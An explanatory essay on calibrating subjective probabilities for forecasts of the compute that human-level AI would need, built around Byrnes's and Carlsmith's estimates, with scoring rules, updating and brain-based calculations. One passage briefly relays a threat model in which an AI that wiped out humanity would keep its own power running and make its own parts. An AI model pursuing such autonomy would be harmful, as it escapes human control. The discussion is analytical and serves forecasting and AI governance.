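# Calibrating subjective probabilities for hard-to-measure technical forecasts

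## What is being estimated, and why it is hard to check

Forecasters sometimes have to put a probability on a technical quantity that nobody can measure yet because the system it describes does not exist. The standard example is the computing power, or compute, that an AI as capable as a human would need. Neuroscientists do not understand the brain well enough to supply the figure either, so existing estimates are personal judgements backed by rough calculation and argument.

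A typical forecast appears in Steven Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (January 2023), which estimates how much compute it would take to run a human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI). Byrnes gave a 75% probability that a single high-end gaming PC of that month, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, could run it at human speed, and 85% that a high-end gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or better. By "human-level" he meant able to invent science and technology as well as the mathematician John von Neumann could. He specified in a footnote that he was considering the point three years after people widely know how to build such a system. He wrote that he could easily imagine his numbers changing after discussion, and that this was a major reason for publishing them.

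The 75% is a *credence*, a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. Byrnes thought the gaming PC was three times as likely to be enough as not. Joseph Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), also describes its probabilities as subjective levels of confidence, not claims about frequencies. The 75% can't be a frequency because there is no series of worlds in which to count how often the PC is enough.

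When a person has stated many credences, we can compare them with how often the claims turn out true. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. A forecaster who gives 75% to each of forty separate claims is well calibrated if about thirty turn out true, overconfident if only twenty do, and underconfident if thirty-eight do. Nobody could judge this without the stated probabilities. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser (2019) gives the example of a forecaster who gets half of his predictions right, which is fine if he held them with 50% confidence and bad if he held them with 90%. He adds that good calibration can be easy to achieve, since anyone can do it by giving 50% to heads on a fair coin.

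### The units

Authors count compute in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations. Each is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that the computer stores in a form like scientific notation. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the legal definition in the EU's AI Act, also counts assignments (storing a value), but the difference is too small to matter for estimates this rough.

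FLOP measures an amount of computation, while *FLOP/s* measures the rate in floating-point operations per second, like litres and litres per second. Byrnes puts the RTX 4090 at 8.3×10¹³ FLOP/s, or 83 trillion operations per second. At that rate, the card performs about 3×10¹⁷ FLOP in an hour and 2.6×10²¹ in a year.

Numbers this large are best compared by *order of magnitude*, which is a factor of ten. For example, 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ are three orders of magnitude apart, a factor of a thousand. 500 metres and 500 kilometres differ by the same factor, and disagreements of that size are common in this field.

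*Running compute* is the FLOP/s needed to operate a finished AI system, and *training compute* is the total FLOP spent to create it. The two can be far apart. For example, the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes Trinity Large, a language model with 400 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), of which 13 billion are active for any one token (a word or piece of a word). Its developers trained it on 17 trillion tokens.

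- Running: the model performs about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, hence 2 × 13 billion = 2.6×10¹⁰ FLOP. At 100 tokens per second that makes 2.6×10¹² FLOP/s, about 3% of what Byrnes's graphics card can do on paper.
- Training: the cost is about 6 FLOP per active parameter and token. *MoRE* (2026), a paper on the design of such models, breaks the 6 down into 2 for the forward pass, which is the same work as in running, and 4 for the backward pass, which computes how to correct the parameters. The total is 6 × 13 billion × 17 trillion, or 1.3×10²⁴ FLOP, the figure that *UberWeb* (2026) lists for this model. The same card would need about 500 years.

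The example also shows that FLOP/s do not account for memory. A gaming PC could not run Trinity Large in this way, however fast its arithmetic, because 400 billion parameters at one byte each take up 400 gigabytes and its graphics card has 24 gigabytes. Carlsmith assumes that memory and the speed of moving data are adequate, and warns that his figures therefore do not show which actual computers would be sufficient.

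Nobody knows the ratio of training compute to running compute for a human-level system either. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label one picture and took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times more. The ratio seems much lower for people. Byrnes estimates that raising a newborn into a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the compute of one year of that engineer's work, and he compares this with the writer Holden Karnofsky's figure of "several hundred million" for AI. Two people who agree on running compute could therefore still differ by seven orders of magnitude on training compute.

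### Enough, the minimum, and the first system

"How much compute does human-level AI need?" can mean at least three things: how much would be enough, what the minimum is, or how much the first such system will actually use. People who seem to disagree about the number have often answered different questions.

Carlsmith uses a bridge to explain the difference between an amount of compute that is enough and the minimum required. If you want to build a brick bridge over the local river, and the only one you know of used 100,000 bricks, you can be confident that 100,000 are enough. But you don't know whether fewer would do, or how many fewer, because you have studied one bridge and haven't derived the limits of bridge-building. Similarly, the human brain performs the tasks, so an amount of compute that reproduces what it does would be enough, given the right software, but a cleverer design might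 need far less. As Carlsmith notes, it is generally easier to show that an amount is enough than to show that it is required.

Carlsmith thinks the popular question of how many FLOP/s are equivalent to the brain is ill-posed until somebody says what the equivalence is for. He says the same about asking how many bricks a steel bridge is "equivalent" to.

How much computing power the first system uses depends on history as well as engineering. It can't use less than the minimum, but it may use more or less than an amount that somebody has shown to be enough. Its builders may have a poor method and enough money to make up for it with more chips. Byrnes asks how much is enough once engineers have had three years to make the method efficient. He considers the objection that only the very first systems matter, which will barely run on the largest computer cluster available, because they will have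 changed the world before any others arrive. He doubts that the first systems will need so large a cluster, since people try out far more ideas on small clusters and a startup or a university group might get there first. He also thinks that cheap later copies are a problem to plan for now. Even if the objection is right, it concerns which question deserves an answer, and a first system that filled a data centre would not show that his 75% was too high.

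People's uses for the number differ in the same way. Some want it to forecast dates. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil made well-known forecasts by asking when available hardware would match the brain. Carlsmith sets out the basic objection that hardware able to run a system is not enough, because somebody must also create the software, which in machine learning means training it. Open Philanthropy wanted his estimate of running compute as one input to an estimate of training compute, which it would then use to judge when developers could afford the training. A date forecast ultimately depends on what the first system will require.

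Others want the number because they hope to regulate hardware. Byrnes argues that a government has some chance of knowing where the dangerous machines are if a human-level AI runs only on thousands of high-end chips, but a poor chance if it runs on a gaming PC. By his account, about 130,000 RTX 4090 cards had already been sold, mostly, it seems, to individuals. European regulators go by training compute instead. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, more than 10²³ FLOP of training is a sign that a model counts as general-purpose, and above 10²⁵ FLOP the AI Act presumes that it poses systemic risk. The Commission must adjust the latter threshold when technology requires it. Trinity Large's training compute falls between the two figures. Byrnes expects limits on training to help less than one might hope, because he thinks a trained system's parameters will leak sooner or later,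 and who can use it will then depend on how much compute it takes to run.

He cares about the estimate for three further reasons. First, an AI that wiped out humanity would have to keep its own power on and make its own replacement parts, which looks far more feasible if it runs on a single graphics card than if every robot it controls needs thousands of them. Second, some sceptics hold that human-level AI would take an impossible amount of electricity, which can't be right if his estimate is even close. Third, some people argue for inventing AGI early, before the world has accumulated too many chips that could run it, but the world already has too many if one gaming PC is enough.

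### Why a weather forecast is easier to check

A weather forecaster who gives a 75% chance of rain tomorrow learns the next day whether it rained. She starts from records of many similar days, people largely agree on what counts as rain, and within a year she has hundreds of outcomes to compare with her forecasts. Muehlhauser lists weather and sport among the data-rich domains, where forecasters may score well partly because the questions are easier, and contrasts them with data-poor domains such as rare disasters or new social movements. The compute needed for human-level AI is at the far end of the data-poor group, because there are no earlier human-level AIs to use as a baseline and the one working example, the brain, is a different kind of machine.

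The target is also loosely defined. When Byrnes wrote, 108 people on the forecasting site Metaculus had estimated how much compute a human-level AI would need five years after one was first demonstrated. Their median was 3×10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the speed of about 3,600 RTX 4090 cards. Byrnes called this too high by at least three and a half orders of magnitude, but then noticed that Metaculus set a much lower bar for "human" than he did. An easier test might well have a larger estimate, since a huge, inefficient system could pass it and still be unable to do von Neumann's work. Part of the gap may therefore come from different definitions of the target rather than disagreement about the compute needed.

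Older forecasts were also hard to check. Muehlhauser quotes one from 1964, that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, and asks what accuracy counts as reliable. Precise wording helps, as in a 1972 forecast that the concentration of carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, but it isn't always enough. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 at about 232 million. The researchers who later checked it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over. Forecasts of how much compute a company uses will be even harder to check than forecasts of population, because the company's records are private.

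The inputs are also uncertain. Most estimates based on the brain multiply the number of synapses (connections between nerve cells) by how often signals cross them and by the FLOP needed to imitate each crossing. Carlsmith's shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), gives ranges that span a factor of ten for the number of synapses, ten for the signal rate and a hundred for the FLOP per crossing. Even these ranges depend on the assumption that signals between cells are the right level of detail. Carlsmith reports that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that a simulation of the brain would need 10¹⁵ FLOP/s if it treated nerve cells as populations and 10⁴³ if it followed single molecules.

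More data alone may not narrow this uncertainty. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 nerve cells, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations. He also describes an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor, where they could observe and change anything. They found interesting structure but not how the chip processes information.

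The last difficulty is that, as Muehlhauser points out, testing methods of forecasting ten years ahead takes at least ten years, and the answer about human-level AI may take decades or never arrive. A working system on a gaming PC would prove that a gaming PC is enough, but failure to build one would prove little unless the author has set a deadline. Byrnes set one of three years, though the three years start only when somebody finds the method. The minimum compute can never be confirmed, because somebody may always build a system that needs less. The compute used by the first system can be known if its makers publish the figure and people agree that it was the first.

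Scoring rules, the formulas that grade probabilities against outcomes, are of little use here because there are few outcomes to grade. If the three years pass and no gaming PC is enough, that won't show that Byrnes was poorly calibrated. Byrnes gave that outcome 25%, and a quarter of a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 75% claims fail.

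## What a stated probability commits its author to

Byrnes's 75% commits him to certain betting odds, even if nobody ever learns the answer. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who founded the theory of subjective probability, understood a credence as a willingness to bet, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives a modern version. Someone with a credence of 75% is indifferent between the two sides of a bet in which the person betting for the claim wins $25 if it is true and loses $75 if it is false. If Byrnes would bet for the claim on these terms but refuse to bet against it, his real credence is higher than 75%.

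A person's credences must also fit together. Byrnes's other forecast, of 85%, was for a 2033 gaming PC at a fifth of the speed. If the 2023 machine is fast enough, so is the 2033 one, unless PCs get much slower, so he could not consistently have given the 2033 machine less than 75%. The extra 10 points are for the case where only the 2033 machine is fast enough, and they come out of the 25 points he left for the 2023 machine being too slow. So if somebody proved only that the 2023 machine is too slow, his two forecasts would commit him to giving the 2033 machine 10/25, or 40%, though he never stated that figure.

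### How to grade a 75% claim

*Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) presents a *scoring rule* as a game against Nature: you state a probability, Nature reveals the outcome, and you pay a penalty that depends on both. The two most popular penalties for yes-or-no claims are:

- The *Brier score*, which is the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A 75% claim costs (1 − 0.75)² = 0.0625 if true and (0 − 0.75)² = 0.5625 if false.
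- The *logarithmic score*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A 75% claim costs −ln 0.75 = 0.288 if true and −ln 0.25 = 1.386 if false.

Lower is better on both. Their useful property is that a forecaster who wants the lowest expected penalty should state what she really believes. Suppose she believes a claim with probability p and reports x. Her expected Brier score is

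p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = p(1 − p) + (x − p)².

The forecaster cannot change p(1 − p), which comes from her own uncertainty. The other term is the added penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when x = p. For the logarithmic score, the expected penalty is −p ln x − (1 − p) ln(1 − x). Its slope is zero where p/x = (1 − p)/(1 − x), which again means x = p. The table shows the expected penalty for different reports when the forecaster believes the probability is 75%.

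| Reported | Brier if true | Brier if false | Expected Brier | Log if true | Log if false | Expected log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.511 | 0.916 | 0.612 |
| 75% | 0.0625 | 0.5625 | 0.1875 | 0.288 | 1.386 | 0.562 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.655 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | 0.245 | 0.010 | 4.605 | 1.159 |
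| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | infinite | infinite |

Statisticians call a scoring rule *strictly proper* if only the honest report has the best expected score (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*). Plausible-looking rules can fail this test. If the penalty were the distance between forecast and outcome, rather than its square, a forecaster who believed 75% would expect a penalty of 0.375 for reporting 75% but only 0.25 for reporting 100%. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives a milder failure, the zero–one score, which counts only whether the forecast was on the right side of 50%, so 51% scores the same as 99%. An honest report still has the best expected score under this rule, but so does any other report on the same side of 50%.

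The Brier and logarithmic scores differ mainly in how they treat extreme claims. Giving 99.9% rather than 99% to a claim that turns out false barely raises the Brier penalty, from 0.980 to 0.998, but raises the logarithmic penalty from 4.6 to 6.9. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) notes that a forecaster who was certain and wrong gets an infinite logarithmic score, which no later success can make up for. That seems harsh for a training exercise but about right for somebody who claims to have ruled out a gaming PC. The difference between 0.1% and 1% matters a good deal if a reader might stop preparing for a possibility because an expert gave it 0.1%.

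An author may also state a whole distribution over the FLOP/s required. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) describes a strictly proper rule for such forecasts, published by Matheson and Winkler in 1976. In effect, the rule takes the probability that the answer is below each possible threshold (10¹² FLOP/s, 10¹³ FLOP/s, and so on), computes its Brier score, and adds up the scores. For quantities like compute, it makes sense to space the thresholds by orders of magnitude, since otherwise the largest values would dominate the total.

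### A good score needs more than calibration

Suppose three forecasters each judge the same 100 claims, of which 60 turn out true.

- Ann gives every claim 60%. She is perfectly calibrated, and her average Brier score is 0.24.
- Ben gives 90% to fifty claims, of which 45 turn out true, and 30% to the other fifty, of which 15 do. He is perfectly calibrated too, but he scores 0.15.
- Carol gives 55% to every claim that turns out true and 45% to every claim that turns out false. She scores 0.2025.

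Carol is badly calibrated, since all of her 55% claims come true and none of her 45% claims do. But she is the forecaster any employer should want, because she can tell true claims from false ones every time. This ability is called *discrimination*, and *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* treats it separately from calibration. Anyone who has seen Carol's record can turn her 55% into something close to 100%, but Ann's forecasts can't be improved in this way because she gives every claim the same probability.

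This limits what a good track record proves, so readers who want to know whether Byrnes understands the brain have to look at his reasons as well as his record.

### Why one forecast cannot reveal calibration

Suppose an author gives a claim a 75% probability, and a critic suspects that only 60% of the author's 75% claims come true. A single result does little to settle the disagreement. If the claim comes true, that outcome was 75/60 = 1.25 times as probable on the author's view as on the critic's, so an onlooker who had thought the two views equally likely would now give the author's view a 56% probability.

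Dozens of forecasts are needed to tell whether claims given a 75% probability come true 75% of the time or only 60%. Over n independent claims with a true rate of 75%, the share that come true has a standard error (its typical chance deviation) of √(0.75 × 0.25/n). For the gap of 0.15 to be at least two standard errors, the standard error must be no more than 0.075, which takes n = 0.1875/0.075² ≈ 33 forecasts. But if the true rate is 60%, the observed share will fall below 60% only about half the time, so a test with 33 forecasts will miss the overconfidence about half the time. Detecting it four times out of five takes about 70 forecasts.

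The forecasts also have to be independent, and it is hard to collect 33 independent forecasts about AI compute. Byrnes could have given probabilities for 33 graphics cards, but they would mostly be right or wrong together because they all depend on the same unknown. Evidence about an author's calibration therefore has to come largely from other questions, and readers must judge how well it applies to forecasts about AI compute.

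### What an objection should do to the number

Since the outcome may never arrive, most of the changes to a credence like Byrnes's will come from arguments. Probability theory gives a rule for these changes, and it is simplest in odds. A credence of 75% is odds of 3 to 1. To update on a piece of evidence, multiply the odds by its *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

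new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a neuroscientist objects to the gaming PC estimate, and Byrnes thinks he was twice as likely to hear an objection this good if the PC isn't enough as if it is. The likelihood ratio is then 1:2, so his odds that the PC is enough fall from 3:1 (75%) to 3:2 (60%).

An objection that halves the odds would move someone from 50% to 33%, but would move someone at 99% only to 98%. Two people can therefore agree about the strength of an objection and still disagree about the conclusion, so comparing likelihood ratios is often more useful than comparing final probabilities.

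The likelihood ratio is hard to estimate. Even a convincing objection has a ratio near 1 to 1 if a clever critic would have raised an equally convincing one against a true claim. An author who asks for objections will receive some whether he is right or wrong, so he learns little from their number and more from their quality. A second objection counts in full only if it is independent of the first. Two independent objections at 1 to 2 would take Byrnes from 3:1 to 3:4, or 43%. If the second critic took the objection from the first critic's paper, Byrnes should stay near 60%, his probability after one objection.

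### Changes that the author already expects

Byrnes can expect discussion to change his numbers and still hold a credence of 75%, but only if the possible changes balance.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that debate will cut his credence to 35%, and that otherwise it will stay at 75%. Then his average future credence is 0.2 × 35% + 0.8 × 75% = 67%, so he should say 67% today. If he publishes 75% until the debate, he is stating a number he doesn't believe, and he expects his Brier score to be (0.75 − 0.67)² = 0.0064 worse.

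To stay at 75% now, he must expect the other outcome to raise his credence to 85%, because 0.2 × 35% + 0.8 × 85% = 75%. A debate that turns up no damaging objection is evidence for the claim, since these numbers imply that such an objection has a 9% chance of turning up if the claim is true and a 52% chance if it is false. Its absence therefore has a likelihood ratio of 91 to 48, or about 1.9, which raises the odds from 3 to 1 to 5.7 to 1, or 85%.

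The general rule is that the expected change in a credence is zero. A sequence with this property is called a *martingale*. The direction of change can still be predictable, as Gregory Lewis (2022) pointed out on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Rational predictions often update predictably*. In the example, Byrnes has an 80% chance of moving up, but the likely rises are small and balance a large, unlikely fall. Lewis's standard case is an event with a deadline, such as a head of state dying in office before a given date. The probability usually drifts down a little each day and occasionally jumps. A steady drift in one direction is therefore only weak evidence that the forecaster is irrational.

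There are still limits on how much change an author can expect. In an essay on worrying about AI risk, Carlsmith writes that you should never think it more than 50% likely that a credence will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. By the same rule, Byrnes can give at most a 50% chance that his 25% doubt will ever reach 50%, and at most a 38% chance (25/65) that it will ever reach 65%, which would lower his credence in the gaming PC to 35%. If he thought a fall to 35% more likely than not, his credence should already be below 75%.

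An author still need not stick to an old number for the sake of consistency. Carlsmith recommends that an author who held 0.1% last year and holds 10% now just say "oops". The rule concerns what the author expects at the time of writing, and later evidence may well surprise him.

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) turns the rule into a test that works without knowing the right credence. It measures a person's movement as the sum of her squared changes in probability, and her uncertainty at any time as p(1 − p), where p is her probability at that time. For someone who updates correctly, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. In the debate example, both are 0.04. In data on nearly 300 geopolitical events from 2011 to 2014, more than 3,000 forecasters moved on average 20% more than their fall in uncertainty justified,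 so they changed their minds too much for what they learned.

We can learn little from applying the test to one author's forecasts on one question. By one of Augenblick and Rabin's cutoffs, a person who starts at 50% would have to swing between 25% and 75% about eleven times before we could reject, at the usual 95% level, the hypothesis that she is updating correctly. Too little movement in a single series is never enough to reject it.

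They also prove that no such limit applies to somebody who reports only a best guess at a quantity. An author who says 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, then 10¹⁷, then 10¹⁴ again may be updating correctly if his uncertainty was wide enough, but nobody can tell unless he said how wide it was. This is a good reason to publish a 90% interval with any best guess about compute.

### How firm is the 75%?

Two people can both say 75% and differ greatly in how easily they would change their minds. The simplest case to model is a process that succeeds with a fixed but unknown frequency, such as a machine that sometimes jams. A *beta distribution* describes a person's beliefs about that frequency with two numbers, (a, b), which act like counts of past successes and failures. Her credence that the next trial succeeds is a/(a + b), and she adds one to a after a success or to b after a failure.

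Suppose two forecasters both give the next trial a 75% chance of success, but one's beliefs about the success frequency follow a Beta(3, 1) distribution and the other's follow Beta(300, 100). If the trial fails, the first moves to Beta(3, 2), or 60%, and the second to Beta(300, 101), or 74.8%. If it succeeds, they move to 80% and 75.06%. Both obey the rule that the expected probability after the trial must equal the current one. For the first forecaster, 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 60% = 75%. But the first forecaster's 90% interval for the frequency is about 37% to 98%, while the second's is about 71% to 78%.

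A credence is more *resilient* the less its holder expects it to move. Resilience differs from confidence in the everyday sense, because a credence can be resilient at 50%, as with a fair coin. It doesn't affect the score on a single claim. Both people score 0.0625 if the next trial succeeds and 0.5625 if it fails. But resilience matters when somebody has to decide whether to gather more evidence first, and gathering more would be nearly pointless for the person at (300, 100).

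Whether a gaming PC is enough for human-level AI isn't a repeated trial, so there are no successes and failures to count. An author can still say how far he expects arguments to move his probability. In the debate example, Byrnes would have a 20% chance of moving by 40 percentage points and an 80% chance of moving by 10, for an average move of 16 points.

### One number and its resilience

Lewis had recommended this kind of statement in an earlier post, *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* (2020). People who are unsure of a number often round it or replace it with a phrase such as "fairly unlikely" to avoid seeming more certain than they are. Lewis thinks this throws away information without telling the reader how unsure the writer is. If your best guess at the chance of a famine is 12% and you write 10%, everyone who uses your figure starts a sixth below your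 best guess.

Lewis cites forecasting research in which even mediocre forecasters scored significantly worse after researchers rounded their probabilities into seven bins. Rounding to the nearest 10% made no significant difference to ordinary forecasters, though it did hurt the best ones. So the extra digit helps most people only slightly, and his main point is that rounding can't be expected to help.

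His alternative is to give the best guess and then its resilience: "12%, but if I spent another five hours on this I'd expect to move by 6 points". The author can instead give an interval for the true value if it will become known, or for what a better-informed judge would say if it may not. Stating resilience is especially useful for forecasts of human-level AI compute, because we can check the author's prediction about his own future credence within weeks, long before we can check the forecast itself. The check is imperfect, since an author who predicted that his estimate wouldn't change can make himself right by refusing to change it.

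The main objection is that the evidence may not justify any single number, such as 75% rather than 74%. A precise credence can also make two different situations look the same to somebody choosing a bet. In Daniel Ellsberg's classic example from 1961, an urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the rest are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". If they want the best expected payoff, no single assignment of probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more probable than blue and the second implies the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that resilience does not help here, because it describes how a person would learn and not how she should bet now.

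A defender of single numbers can answer that the choices may be a mistake. Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that people avoid the unknown colours because in ordinary life a stranger who offers a bet often knows something they don't. This is plausible for the urn, but that reason for caution doesn't apply to estimates of the brain's compute requirements, which nobody can rig. An author who states 75% rather than 74% needs a number to act on, and he can choose 75% because he thinks it slightly better, without claiming that 74% would be wrong.

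### A set of probabilities

Others accept Ellsberg's choices as reasonable and no longer represent a belief with a single number. The philosophers Isaac Levi and James Joyce and the statistician Peter Walley represent a person's state of belief as a set of probability functions. Joyce compares this set to a committee whose members each hold precise credences that fit the evidence. They all give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, but for a coin of unknown bias they may give any figure from 0 to 100%, and the person can decline to bet either way.

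An author who took this view might report 60% to 85% for the gaming PC. Each member of the committee updates separately by the odds rule, so an objection with a likelihood ratio of 1 to 2 lowers the range to 43% to 74%. The range is not an interval estimate of a true probability, and no member has to be more likely to be right than another.

The standard objection is *dilation*, where learning something widens the range. Roger White's 2010 example uses a fair coin and a statement you know nothing about. White writes the statement on one side of the coin and its negation on the other, with whichever is true on the heads side, and paints over the heads and tails markings. Before the toss, every member of your committee gives heads 50%. The coin lands with the statement face up, which means it landed heads if and only if the statement is true. Your credence in heads must now equal your credence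 in the statement, which runs from 0 to 100%. The same would have happened if the negation had come up, so you knew before the toss that your credence in heads would widen from 50% to the full range.

This seems to violate the rule that expected changes must be made at once. The usual reply is that each member of the committee obeys the rule. A member who gives the statement 80% moves to 80% on heads if the statement lands face up and to 20% if its negation does, and these average 50%. Both outcomes give the same range, but the sets differ because the members swap places within it. The toss is also relevant, despite first appearances, to anyone who gives the statement a credence other than 50%. On this view, the apparent violation comes from mistaking the range for the whole belief.

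Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, add that similar losses of opinion occur under a much broader class of theories, so dilation is not unique to sets of probabilities. Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the "Problem" of dilation*, examine whether changing the updating rule or excluding the sets that dilate could avoid the problem.

The reply seems good enough as a defence of the theory, but it is awkward for an author who wants to publish a range. If the range isn't the whole belief, readers who see only "60% to 85%" can't update it correctly alongside related claims. Very wide ranges also have a more practical problem. Someone who starts at 0 to 100% stays there after any ordinary evidence, because multiplying odds of zero or infinity changes nothing. Walley answers that complete ignorance really is a trivial state, and that someone who starts with a slightly narrower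 range can learn normally.

A range is also harder to grade. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) points out that the standard scoring rules are for precise forecasts. If the gaming PC turns out to be enough, a forecast of 60% to 85% has a Brier score between 0.0225 and 0.16. An author could also make the range wide enough to include a good score whatever happens.

A range is most informative when the author explains what would lead to each end. Byrnes might put his credence at 90% if signals between cells are the right level of detail and 5% if they are not. He can report both figures and add that he thinks the first case is about 82% likely. Readers can then calculate his overall 75%, or replace the 82% with a probability based on their own view of the brain.

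### Separate scales for likelihood and confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises thousands of findings of very uneven quality, rates the probability of a result separately from the quality of the support for it. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines the two scales. *Likelihood* is a probability in words: "likely" means 66–100%, "very likely" 90–100% and "virtually certain" 99–100%. *Confidence* runs from "very low" to "very high" and depends on the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and on the level of agreement within the evidence and among experts (low, medium or high). Mastrandrea and colleagues say that confidence should not be read as a probability.

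Authors can't use the two scales for every finding. If a variable is ambiguous, or the processes behind it are poorly known or can't be measured, they should describe the evidence and agreement and explain what governs the variable, without assigning even a confidence level. If they can give an order of magnitude, they should assign confidence where possible. They may state a probability for an event only if their confidence in it is high or very high. They must not use "about as likely as not", which means 33–66%, to mean "we don't know".

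Under the IPCC's rules, Byrnes should probably not have published a probability of 75%. How much compute a human-level AI needs is poorly understood and nobody can measure it, so an IPCC author would be more likely to write "limited evidence, low agreement" and discuss the reasons.

The IPCC went on to use both scales in the technical summary and the summary for policymakers of its 2013 report on the physical science of climate change, according to the copy at GreenFacts. *Treatment of uncertainties in the IPCC* (Jebeile and Drouet, 2014) describes the underlying task of combining assessments of different kinds of uncertainty as difficult.

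The main objection is that readers get no number where they most need one. A government deciding whether to regulate graphics cards can't multiply "limited evidence" by the harm from being wrong, so its officials, who know less than the scientists, will have to invent a probability themselves. The likelihood terms are also coarse, since both 70% and 95% count as "likely". Mastrandrea and colleagues themselves mention evidence that readers interpret such words differently depending on how serious the consequences seem.

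In the IPCC's defence, a number in an official report carries authority, and readers may not notice that one 75% rests on decades of measurements and another on a few experts' intuitions. The IPCC also tells its authors to publish a "traceable account" of how they reached each judgement, and to give a numerical range or a full distribution instead of the verbal terms when they know enough. It warns that experts tend to underestimate structural uncertainty. For a calculated estimate, this includes *model doubt*, the probability that the calculation itself has the wrong structure.

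This defence is stronger for a panel that speaks for a whole field than for a single author. Byrnes wrote under his own name to readers who could argue with him in the comments, and he could say his evidence was thin in the same paragraph as the 75%. An author in that position can use the IPCC's terms for evidence and agreement without accepting its ban on numbers, for example by writing "75%; limited evidence and low agreement; I expect a month of discussion to move me by about 16 points."

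## Building a probability from factors uncertain by powers of ten

An author can support a probability with more than intuition by splitting the unknown quantity into factors, putting a range on each and calculating the result. When each range spans a factor of ten or a hundred, the result depends heavily on how the author combines them. Carlsmith's report on the brain is a useful example. He consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods of estimating the compute needed to run a system that matches the brain. His colleague Ajeya Cotra used the results to forecast training compute.

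### Four ways to get from the brain to a number

He gives most weight to the *mechanistic method*, which adds up the FLOP/s needed to imitate the brain's working parts. Imitating every molecule would take an enormous amount of compute, so he has to decide what to leave out. He reasons that processes inside a cell can affect the brain's performance only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells. If a model gets those signals right, it can ignore the rest of the cell's chemistry.

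The main signals are *spikes*, electrical pulses that travel down a nerve cell's fibre and reach other cells through synapses. Carlsmith assumes that the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, that each receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, and that it takes 1 to 100 FLOP to imitate what a spike does when it arrives. One FLOP covers a single change to the receiving cell's voltage, and the other two orders of magnitude leave room for complications. The ends of the range are:

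- Low: 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s.
- High: 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

The model must also compute when each of the brain's 10¹¹ nerve cells fires. That takes about 100 FLOP/s per cell in a simple model and a million in a detailed one, so the total is again 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The estimates for learning fall in much the same range. Cells also affect one another through diffusing chemicals, electric fields and perhaps blood flow, but Carlsmith expects these to add little because they are mostly slower, less precise or rarer than spikes, or less clearly relevant to what the brain does.

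These matching ranges are weaker support than they look. Carlsmith explains that he did not derive each range separately. He started from 1 FLOP per spike and noticed that another factor of 10 to 100 would cover many of the more complex models. Adding the three ranges of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ would strictly give 3×10¹³ to 3×10¹⁷, but he thinks they are too arbitrary for that correction to matter.

The *functional method* starts from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scales up. Hans Moravec estimated that the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, does 10⁹ calculations per second if its job is to detect edges and motion. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times bigger than the retina, depending on whether you compare mass, volume, cells, synapses or energy use, which gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second for the brain. But the retina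 also does other things, such as anticipating movement and adapting to different lighting. Neural networks that predict its output seem to need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which is four to five orders of magnitude more than Moravec's estimate for the retina. Scaling up by the same factors gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain.

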